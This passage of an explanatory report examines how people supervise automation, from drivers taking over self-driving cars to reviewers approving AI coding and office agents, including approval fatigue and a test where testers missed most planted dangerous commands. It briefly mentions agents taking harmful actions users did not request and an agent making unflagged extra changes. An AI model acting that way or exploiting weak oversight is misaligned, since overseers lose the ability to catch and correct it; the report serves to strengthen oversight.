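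Most studies report a single takeover time, measured from the request (or the dangerous event, if there was no request) until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, apparently from this collection.

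Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within studies, compared studies with one another, and combined both comparisons in a statistical model. All three analyses linked faster takeovers to urgent situations and to requests that drivers could hear or feel. Drivers also took over faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and more slowly if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

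Takeover time reflects how long people choose to wait as well as how long they need, so 2.72 seconds is not simply the time a driver needs. People respond faster when they have less time, whether or not they are ready. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers who had 3 seconds took over in 1.14 seconds on average, while those who had 7 seconds took 3.04. In one study with a 60-second countdown, the average was 19.8 seconds.

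An average also conceals the slowest drivers. Liang and colleagues found that a substantial minority take much longer than the mean, and they propose setting the time budget, the notice that the car gives, as

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Liang and colleagues subtracted average takeover times from the time budgets that various studies had recommended. The mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the mean buffer left over was 6.00 seconds, for a total of 8.65. A driver at the 90th percentile of the Tetris group's takeover times would need seven or eight of those seconds just to switch off the automation. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to predict each driver's takeover time and adjust the notice accordingly. This is sensible in principle, but it requires a reliable prediction and a car that can detect early enough when it is reaching its limits. Drivers may also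 mistake very early requests for false alarms.

How much notice is enough also depends on what the designer wants the driver to achieve. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites separate studies in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice, reacted most safely with 7, and were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30. In *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, a simulator study from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, 50 people played a tablet game while the car drove. Those with four seconds' notice looked at 29% of the places where a hazard might emerge, and those with six seconds still looked at only 47%.

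The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a simulator study of 97 people who read, ate, did puzzles or used a phone while the car drove. The rules for automated lane keeping require a takeover within ten seconds. Some participants took longer, though nobody had told them about the limit. Participants rarely checked their mirrors, and some kept using the phone after they started driving. Those drivers took over quickly, so they would score among the best if takeover time were the only measure.

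Drivers can get far less notice on real roads. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests in which two cars reached the limits of their lane keeping and issued a takeover request only about half a second before leaving the lane. A request that late doesn't help a driver who isn't already watching the road and holding the wheel.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

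Even a driver who is watching may not act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo employees on a track in Sweden. Each sat at the wheel of a car that drove itself behind another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around a car-shaped balloon or a full garbage bag, leaving the participant about three seconds to avoid it.

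In the first experiment, the researchers simply told 30 drivers to supervise, and the car braked by itself. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked.

The other 76 drivers had a car that would neither brake nor warn them. They also got more instruction, and reminders whenever they looked away for too long.

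| Instruction | Reminders | Drivers who hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | Eyes on the road | 5 of 16 |
| Half-hour class, with videos of situations the car could not handle | Eyes on the road | 7 of 30 |
| The same class | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 39%. As intended, the reminders made drivers look at the road more and mostly keep their hands on the wheel when the rule required it. But many of those who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or realised too late that it wouldn't. They had learned in the class that the car could not detect objects on the road, but after it drove flawlessly for half an hour, they apparently came to believe that it could.

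Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the others. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some of those who crashed may have reported high trust to explain to themselves why they hadn't acted. Still, their behaviour is consistent with having trusted the car. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used videos of the same 76 drivers to time when each one looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed generally did each of these later, and some never touched the wheel.

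Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no detectable difference to when they responded. The rule put their hands where they could steer but gave them no reason to think they had to. A moderate benefit is still possible, because each group had only 30 drivers. The results are compatible with anything from about 16 percentage points fewer crashes under the rule to 29 points more.

The experiment doesn't show that attention is unimportant either. Among drivers who had taken the class, 38% of those who crashed looked away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. No group drove by hand, so nobody knows how many ordinary drivers would have hit the obstacle. The participants knew they were in a study and had two staff members in the car, and some said that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous.

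*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a 2026 newspaper column, uses the Volvo result as a warning about human control of AI in general. Generalizing from the drivers' mistaken expectations is reasonable, because those could occur in any job, but the 28% figure comes from a surprise that gave drivers three seconds to respond.

Victor and colleagues conclude that a car should either cope without the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver leads and shares control at all times. They did not test shared control. Practice may teach drivers more than a class, since Zhang and colleagues found that people responded faster if they had already been through a takeover. But the practice probably has to resemble the eventual failure. Fifteen minutes before they reached a garbage bag in the road, the 16 drivers with the manual had experienced their car drifting into the next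 lane. Six of them let it drift, and five of the 16 still hit the bag.

### What driver monitoring can detect

Driver monitoring systems track the driver's eyes with a camera, or detect hands with a sensor in the steering wheel, and warn a driver who seems inattentive. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, European rules required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a sound after 30. The Volvo result suggests that such systems can check where drivers are looking and whether they are holding the wheel, but not what they expect the car to do.

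Recent research supports using these signals within that limit. Liang and colleagues rate the driver's gaze and physical readiness as the best-tested predictors of takeover time and consider them ready for use in cars. They consider bodily signals such as heart rate optional. These findings concern how soon a driver will respond, not whether the response will be right.

Monitoring a driver for longer might reveal more. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an analysis of the Volvo drivers' behaviour during the half hour before the obstacle. Three patterns were associated with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, staring straight ahead too much, and responding slowly to reminders. Looking at the road too little was the most common, appearing in 70% of those who crashed. A camera that only checks for eyes on the road would not flag a driver who stares straight ahead. Response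 times to reminders are easy to log, but researchers would have to show that these patterns predict crashes in other drivers before a monitoring system relied on them.

Even supervisors who monitor well don't respond to hazards as drivers do. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, people supervised a car that steered itself and had to respond to hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. They reacted later and closer to a collision than people who were driving. Most of the manual drivers had begun to respond before the hazard fully developed.

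How the system responds to an inattentive driver matters as much as detecting one. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024) quotes a driver who sometimes switched off the automation by accident while trying to prove that their hands were on the wheel. Another driver forgot to nudge the wheel during a phone call, and after some beeping the car stopped steering and told them to take over. Cutting off the steering may deter drivers from being careless again, but it gives them control just when the system has found them least ready. It would be safer for the car to slow down and keep steering until the driver is clearly paying attention again. In one of the Volvo experiments, the stronger reminder came with gentle braking, which drivers can feel without looking at a screen.

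### What a display should show

Once people are paying attention, they still have to find out what the agent has been doing. A transparent reactor display might show that the agent is holding the temperature steady by opening the cooling valve, that pump pressure is falling, and that the valve will probably reach its limit in ten minutes. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, adds that the display should show the raw data the agent is using. An operator can then check whether the agent's explanation is true.

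Wickens argues that transparency could be a "free lunch" because it might reduce the harm from failures while keeping the benefits of automation. If people lose their understanding when a machine does more because they can't see what it is doing, a better display could correct that without reducing the automation. But if they remember less because they haven't done the work themselves, the remedy is to automate less, which sacrifices some of the benefit.

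In his first experiment, some participants steered a simulated robotic arm along a line that showed the best path, while others had an autopilot that followed the line. After six successful trials, the line led into a table. The autopilot had given the best performance until then, but the people using it coped worst with the failure, which is the problem transparency would have to reduce. Those who steered along the line themselves had also benefited from it, and their performance suffered little when it was wrong.

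The second experiment tested transparency directly, with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. An aid advised them how to keep aircraft apart, for example by telling one to climb. After a period of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one aircraft too close to another. Half the participants also had a side view that showed altitudes graphically, which the ordinary radar screen did not. At this first failure, performance dropped sharply among participants without the side view and much less among those with it. Participants with the side view also performed slightly better in routine conditions and answered more questions about the traffic correctly.

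This is good evidence that the right display can reduce the effects of a failure, but it's less clear that transparency about the machine was responsible. The side view showed controllers the traffic more clearly rather than explaining the aid's reasoning, and it might have helped them just as much with no aid at all. This may be good news for designers, since showing the state of the world is often easier than explaining an algorithm. Wickens also acknowledges that the experiment did not include a failure of a less automated aid, so it tested only part of the argument.

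The participants were also deciding throughout whether to accept each piece of advice, so the experiment does not resolve the National Academies' objection that a display helps only someone who is already looking at it. To meet that objection, a designer has to add an alert that brings people to the display and make the display clear to someone who has not been watching for the past hour.

Showing who has control matters during a takeover too. In *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, the automation had to step in during most takeovers because drivers responded too late, but most drivers believed they had handled the takeover themselves. This mistake was most common with the plain display. Adding a colour theme sped up responses by an average of 0.42 seconds with red and 0.15 seconds with blue, although the difference between the two colours was not statistically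 significant.

### Catching up on what happened

People often can't understand a process from its current state alone. Suppose the search operator returns from a ten-minute phone call and finds one aircraft hovering over a ridge. The map shows where the aircraft is, but not that it turned back twice because of the wind. A system can supply this history as a replay, a timeline with bookmarks at important events, or a written list of changes.

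A list of what changed is probably a better way to update a returning person than a replay, although replay is the most obvious idea. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), St. John, Smallman and Manes found that an instant replay was less useful than an explicit list of changes. Someone watching a replay has to pick out the important changes from everything else that moved, while the real situation continues to develop. Replaying a ten-minute absence at ten times normal speed also takes a minute, whereas a list of five changes might take fifteen seconds to read.

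Timelines have worked better. In *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014), people supervising a simulated mission with uncrewed aircraft recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately when they had an interactive timeline of past events. But they had been following the mission before the interruption. Someone who was never following it may first need a short account of the goal and the plan to make sense of a list of events.

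The simplest aid is to tell people early that a handover is coming. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) reviews laboratory experiments in which people worked for one to three hours. Switching between tasks generally became harder as they tired, but a cue or some time to prepare made it easier. In another experiment, people became worse at deliberately directing their attention as they tired, but conspicuous signals still caught it as well as before. An alarm can therefore get a tired operator's attention, unless the operator has learned to ignore alarms because too many were false or trivial.

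*When there is no rush to take over* describes a three-stage request that gives the driver information, then a warning, then a command. It is designed for cars whose exit from the motorway is known in advance. In the reactor example, the agent could likewise have started by mentioning the falling pump pressure when the valve was 85 percent open, about ten minutes before the valve reached its limit. The operator would then have had about fourteen minutes instead of four, and could have finished a line of the form before turning to the console.

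A briefing also has to reach the operator and be understood. According to *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, teams whose members successfully pass on critical information have better awareness and complete their missions more often. This is a correlation, and good teams may do everything better. Still, it suggests logging whether the operator took in the message, because in a log of sent messages an ignored alarm would look the same as a successful briefing.

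### A checklist for the first ten seconds

The checklist below combines the evidence in this section and applies it to the reactor. The individual items have some support, but the checklist as a whole is untested.

| What the operator needs | At the reactor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A signal they can hear or feel | A distinctive tone, used only for handovers | Drivers respond faster to sound or vibration than to a visual request alone |
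| The problem | "Reactor two: cooling is failing." | People need a starting point for understanding the situation |
| Who has control, and what the agent can't do | "Agent has control but cannot fix it." | Volvo drivers waited for the car to act, and other drivers misjudged who had acted |
| The time left | "Four minutes left." | People who know how long they have can decide whether to investigate first |
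| Where to look | "Check pump pressure." | Drivers in the UK study rarely looked in their mirrors |
| The decision | "Start backup pump or stop batch." | Looking at a problem doesn't tell people that they have to act |

The 24 spoken words take a little under ten seconds at an ordinary pace. Anything else, such as the history of the valve or the agent's confidence in its diagnosis, belongs on the display beside the pump pressure. The agent should keep doing what it can until the operator takes over. Asking the operator to choose between the pump and the batch confirms understanding better than an "OK" button, because people can press "OK" without understanding anything.

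A driver with seven seconds to take over has time for only a sound and perhaps three words, such as "Brake, stopped car". The car should already be slowing down when it gives this warning.

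## Keeping people engaged when they supervise AI agents in software and office work

The reactor agent needs its operator once in an hour, and the operator then has four minutes to respond. An AI agent that writes software may ask for permission dozens of times a day, usually to do something harmless, and it can generally wait for an answer. Approving requests without reading them is therefore a bigger problem than responding slowly.

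### The job in late 2026

Someone who supervises an AI agent sets a goal, such as repairing an online shop's checkout page, and leaves the agent to work out the steps. The agent reads files, changes code, runs commands and tests the result. The supervisor approves some of these steps or reviews the finished work, often while other agents work on other goals.

The AI company Anthropic reports that people who use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The agent usually works for less than a minute before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. But according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the length that only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

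Unlike a pilot, who can read altitude and speed at a glance throughout a flight, a person supervising an AI agent has no continuous display of how the work is going. The agent instead leaves a long trail of commands, messages and changed files. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, Anthropic estimated that even its non-technical staff would need half their working time to read everything their agents produced in a day. Pilots also have to train and hold a licence, while anyone with a subscription can supervise an agent. One advantage for the supervisor is that an agent can usually stop and wait, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

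Anthropic's estimate comes from an October 2026 report on its own staff. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* gives more of the figures. "Meta-work", which means setting up, directing and supervising agents, rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These percentages don't measure how much of their time people spent on it. The agents also spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. That figure includes time when the person had gone home for the night (Neely, 2026, *Human oversight wears out the overseer*), so it is a poor measure of how busy people were.

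The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. Respondents estimated that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but that they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and trying again. These figures are self-reported, and an AI company sponsors the institute that published them. Still, 41% admitted that they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they couldn't explain, which few people would have a reason to exaggerate.

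### How approving wears down the approver

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the current design of agents wears down the people who are supposed to oversee them. Users want the agent to finish their work, but they must also judge whether each step is safe. To do that, they need to know the task well, remember what the agent has already done, follow its plan and foresee side effects. The information they need is scattered across the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools and the messages between its parts, and it appears faster than they can read it.

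When an agent keeps asking for permission and the decisions are routine, people tend to answer by habit and don't easily switch to careful thinking in the middle of a task. This leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both make agents, identify this as a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action.

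Users also take shortcuts when supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the error.

The last part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument that "oversight degrades the overseer" is a feedback loop. Developers may treat approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it in training. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident, simplified summaries, which make careless approval even easier.

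Mitchell and colleagues argue persuasively about habit, but they ran no experiments. The feedback loop is the most speculative part of their argument. They cite evidence that people prefer AI models that agree with them, but they don't show that any agent has changed in response to tired reviewers.

"Fatigue" also refers to two different problems. One is tiredness, which calls for a break. The other is a habit of approving requests automatically, which reviewers learn when the right answer is nearly always yes. A break probably won't change that habit, so these reviewers need fewer and better questions.

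Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action partway through a plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and usage data show that people do change how they supervise.

### What people do with requests for permission

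Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a mistake. Still, the contrast suggests that people engage more with plans than with permission requests, perhaps because a plan gives them something to decide.

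Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, rejected the command. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other let through, which implies the following breakdown:

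| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers rejected about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. Adding a person who saw every request would therefore have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to just 943.

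Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with fatigue, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The early figure matters more to a designer because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it, before they had much chance to tire. Breaks alone would therefore probably leave reviewers still approving most dangerous commands.

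Real developers might be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the automated check blocks safe ones. These are good reasons not to apply the exact numbers elsewhere, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%.

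Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky tasks.

As people gain experience, they approve fewer steps individually. In Anthropic's earlier usage study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of the agent's stretches of work.

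Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. This has some support, since the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which requires some understanding of the work. But interruptions may have increased partly because users who no longer approve every step can't stop the agent by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt it instead. The study also can't show how many errors these users missed.

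### Accepting the machine's answer

Routine requests give people little to think about, but people also accept wrong answers to questions that require thought. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over part of a task while still judging the result, as people do with a calculator.

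In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. The pen costs 50 cents, but many people would say $1. A third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

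| Condition | Puzzles solved correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, with the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, with the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some of them would have chosen the same tempting wrong answer on their own. The table gives a fairer measure, showing that a wrong chatbot reduced accuracy by about 14 percentage points, even though people consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. People with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without one, although about half of its answers were wrong.

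In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle, which put them in a position much like a hurried reviewer's. Among participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where it was wrong was 20.4% without a time limit and 12.1% with one.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received from the chatbot, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also did much better without the chatbot, solving the puzzle 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others. When a chatbot was available but wrong, these rates fell to 45.5% and 30.7%. Wrong advice therefore still reduced accuracy by about 19 points among people with bonuses and feedback, and by about 12 among those without.

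These were short puzzles with a chatbot, so they can't show how often someone would accept an agent's error in a long project. The feedback would also be hard to reproduce at work, where a reviewer may not find out for weeks whether an approval was a mistake. Planting known errors is one way to give reviewers feedback sooner.

### The proposed remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues want agent developers and the organisations that use agents to share responsibility for keeping reviewers attentive. They propose six kinds of remedy. The last column of the table below gives the closest test of each from the research described so far.

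| Remedy | Example | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's | Experiments with individual pieces of advice, not long agent sessions |
| Better choice of decisions | Automated checks handle routine actions, and related changes arrive together | Anthropic tested an automated check, but not grouped changes |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The employer plants known errors and tracks review times | A planted command exposed poor checking, but nobody tested whether telling the testers would have improved it |
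| Training | Reviewers learn what kinds of error to expect | Volvo drivers who had taken a class still expected the car to avoid an obstacle |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take breaks and sometimes do the task without AI | Ten minutes of manual work improved monitoring in a flight simulation |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise and don't gain from approving | Bonuses and feedback together doubled the rejection of wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles |

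Most of this evidence is indirect. Two of the monitoring ideas are new proposals. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and the other whether an agent's summaries become easier to skim as reviewers tire. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. If an employer rewards longer reviews, for example, reviewers can leave a request open while they do something else.

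One friction remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a machine's suggestion. Reviewers might have to record their own decision first, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" They might also choose whether and when to see the AI's answer. Forcing should help because reviewers who have already reached a conclusion can compare it with the agent's.

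Researchers have tested forcing on tasks with a single decision. For example, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment with wrong nutrition advice. Mitchell and colleagues treat forcing as a way to reduce overreliance, but they give no figures for the accuracy it adds or the time it takes. It may work less well for someone who reviews an agent all day, because writing a reason can become as automatic as clicking "approve".

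A designer can still estimate when forcing reviewers to write a reason would be worth the time. Suppose writing a reason takes 20 seconds and raises the share of harmful requests that the reviewer rejects by 22 percentage points. Bonuses and feedback produced this improvement in the puzzles, so it may be optimistic here. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, the reviewer has to write about 455 reasons to catch one more harmful request, which takes two and a half hours. If 1 in 20 is harmful, it takes about 91 reasons, or half an hour. Forcing therefore makes most sense for the small set of requests that are most likely to be harmful or would do the most damage.

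Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Low satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor reason to abandon a forcing device, but designers can't ignore them, because annoyed users look for ways to avoid the interruptions. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the tool not to ask again about commands.

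### One reviewer and 100 requests an hour

Suppose a company has 50 agents that answer customers, correct accounts and pay suppliers. Each agent takes 20 actions an hour, and 10% of the actions go to one reviewer for approval.

50 × 20 × 0.10 = 100 requests an hour

3,600 seconds / 100 requests = 36 seconds per request

The reviewer has 36 seconds for each request only if they do no other work and take no breaks. If a proper check takes two minutes, 100 requests an hour need 200 minutes of checking, which is more than three people's work. HackerNoon's *The Oversight Fatigue Problem* uses the same numbers and also arrives at more than three full-time staff. One reviewer who spent two minutes on each request would finish 30 an hour and have 560 waiting at the end of an eight-hour day, so most people would speed up instead.

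The reviewer would reach the fiftieth request within half an hour. If one request an hour were harmful and the reviewer caught 5% of them from then on, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, the reviewer would probably miss all eight in an eight-hour day. The records would still show that a person had approved every request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and notes that it can exist long before anything visibly fails.

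When something does fail, the reviewer may get the blame, even if they had 36 seconds for each decision. The Straits Times column on human control of AI describes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person absorbs responsibility for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

Sending fewer requests can be safer because each one uses up some of the reviewer's limited attention, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose a system sends 100 requests an hour that include every harmful action, but the reviewer catches only 14% of those actions. A more selective system might send ten requests an hour that include 80% of the harmful actions. With time to read each request, the reviewer might catch 60% of those actions, or 48% of all harmful actions (0.80 × 0.60). The 60% is a guess, but the selective system would catch more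 harmful actions as long as that figure was above 17.5%.

The company could start its redesign by sorting actions by how easily they can be undone. An automated check would screen the easily reversible ones, such as saving a draft reply, and the reviewer would judge the irreversible ones. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible. At that rate, the reviewer would see 8 of the 1,000 actions an hour.

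The company could also have people make decisions early in the plan. Suppose the shop has overcharged 400 customers and an agent has to credit their accounts. Under the original rule, the reviewer would approve about 40 of these credits one at a time. In the new design, the agent first asks which customers qualify and how much each can receive, then issues the credits within those limits. The reviewer has to understand the problem to answer, and the answer determines all the credits that follow. Claude Code already does something similar. The most common reason it stops is to offer a choice between approaches.

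Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, so an automated check should compare each action with the plan and send any that differ back to the reviewer. The reviewer should also be able to change a plan, not just accept or reject it. Amazon's Bedrock Agents service already offers both simple confirmation and an option to change an action's details or add information, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

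For irreversible actions, the reviewer would state a reason before approving. If an agent wants to pay a supplier $48,000, the screen first shows the invoice, the order and the fact that the supplier's bank details changed on Tuesday. The reviewer chooses to pay, hold or reject, and writes a few words explaining why. The agent's recommendation and reasons appear only after that. If each written reason takes 20 seconds, writing eight an hour takes less than three minutes, while writing 100 would take 33.

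If each agent starts a new job about every ten hours, the reviewer's hour might look like this:

| Work | Number an hour | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for new jobs | 5 | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Irreversible actions | 8 | 2 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Blocked actions for which the agent found no alternative | 2 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| A finished job, chosen at random | 1 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
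| All work | 16 | | 40 minutes |

The result depends heavily on the share of irreversible actions. For Anthropic's estimate, an AI model classified actions from many kinds of customer, nearly half of them in software engineering. Agents that pay suppliers may well have a higher share. At 3%, there would be 30 irreversible actions an hour, and reviewing those alone would take the whole hour. The company should measure its own share before it decides how many agents one person can supervise.

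The redesign also relies on the automated check. If the agents attempted one dangerous action an hour beyond those the rules reserved for the reviewer, a check that missed 11% of these would let nearly one through in an eight-hour day. Spending limits, backups and restricted access to accounts would reduce the damage without requiring anyone's attention.

### Judging outcomes instead of steps

Some people think that humans shouldn't review individual actions at all. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, by an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks, argues that people should evaluate outcomes, check that the system stayed within its limits and give feedback to improve it. In its example, an agent repairs a network at 2 a.m. within limits set by people, and someone reviews a summary of its changes in the morning.

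The evidence supports this view for routine steps. Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did, and such checks can run with few interruptions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that its automated review mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that automated checks are better than constant requests for approval, but points out that Anthropic's check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

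For other decisions, judging outcomes has serious weaknesses. A review the next morning comes too late to stop a payment, and it can miss whatever the record leaves out. In the TechRadar article's second example, a poorly controlled agent fixes a similar fault but also makes three other changes. Its rules don't require it to flag them, so the person who reads the log assumes that nothing is wrong. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the agent's own summary, such as bank statements, customer complaints or a test that someone else wrote.

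People who see only results may also understand too little of the work to judge them. The Los Angeles Times describes a junior software engineer who pasted in thousands of lines of AI-generated code before going to bed. Part of it was broken, and a senior engineer had to untangle it while the junior engineer struggled to explain it. Reviewing the outcome revealed the fault, but repairing it required someone who understood the code.

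The best division probably leaves routine steps to automated checks and has people judge plans, irreversible actions and a sample of results. People also need to learn what the agents do, and Neely suggests that they learn this by reading every output early in a deployment. The company with 50 agents could therefore start with two. Together these would take about 40 actions an hour, leaving the reviewer a minute and a half to read each one.

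## Testing the division of work and keeping it sound over months

A company that starts with two agents learns how its reviewer copes in the first weeks, when the work is new and everyone is paying attention, but not whether the same reviewer will catch a serious error six months later. Designers therefore need to run a trial that includes a real surprise before the system goes into use, and to keep checking afterwards.

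Working through a design on paper can't replace testing the division of work or checking that it stays sound. SafeTeam states that its method for dividing tasks won't ensure safety on its own, and recommends that designers weigh the result against technical and organisational requirements while changes are still cheap.

### A trial with an unannounced failure

Suppose a plant is choosing between two ways to divide the work on the batch reactor. In design A, the agent runs the whole batch and the operator watches. In design B, the operator decides when to add each ingredient and how fast, and the agent controls the cooling. Design B should keep the operator better informed, but it might produce worse batches, so the trial has to compare how well the two designs perform both in routine operation and when the operator has to return to manual control.

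The participants should be working operators with the training they would normally get, because students don't know what an ordinary batch looks like and the engineers who built the agent know more about how it can fail than operators would. The simulated control room should also include the paperwork and phone calls that compete for attention in the real one.

The simulator should then run without incident for at least an hour, and preferably for several ordinary shifts. A failure in the tenth minute is unrealistic because the participant has only just sat down, and a real operator may wait months for one.

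The failure should be unannounced and in the agent itself. For example, the agent's temperature reading could freeze at the normal value, so the agent stops opening the cooling valve and raises no alarm while a separate gauge shows the temperature rising. A pump failure that the agent handles correctly is also worth testing, but as the dispute over the nuclear simulator showed, it doesn't reveal how people cope when the agent itself fails.

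In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) provide a model for testing the division of work. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and secretly disabled the warnings that tell a crew about failed instruments. The copilot worked for the experimenters and carried out routine tasks on request, but did not point out anything odd. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked on a problem, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

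If Casner and colleagues had recorded only whether pilots noticed the problem, every pilot would have passed. The reactor trial should therefore record separately when operators notice the failure, whether they find its cause and whether they keep the batch safe. The designer should also decide before the trial what result would settle the choice of design. For example, the plant might adopt design B if the share of operators who catch the failure rises by at least 20 percentage points and the yield drops by no more than 2%. Without such a rule, people may be tempted to emphasise whichever measure favours the design they already prefer.

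### How many people the trial needs

A participant can be truly surprised only once. After the agent has failed, the operator suspects that the experimenters will make it fail again. A second failure therefore tests an operator who is probably watching more closely than the plant's operators will on an ordinary day. Casner and colleagues gave each pilot three failures, so the pilots may well have expected trouble by the third.

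This means that each operator supplies only one usable answer to the question of whether people catch an unexpected failure. If p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates with the two designs, the number of operators needed for each design is roughly

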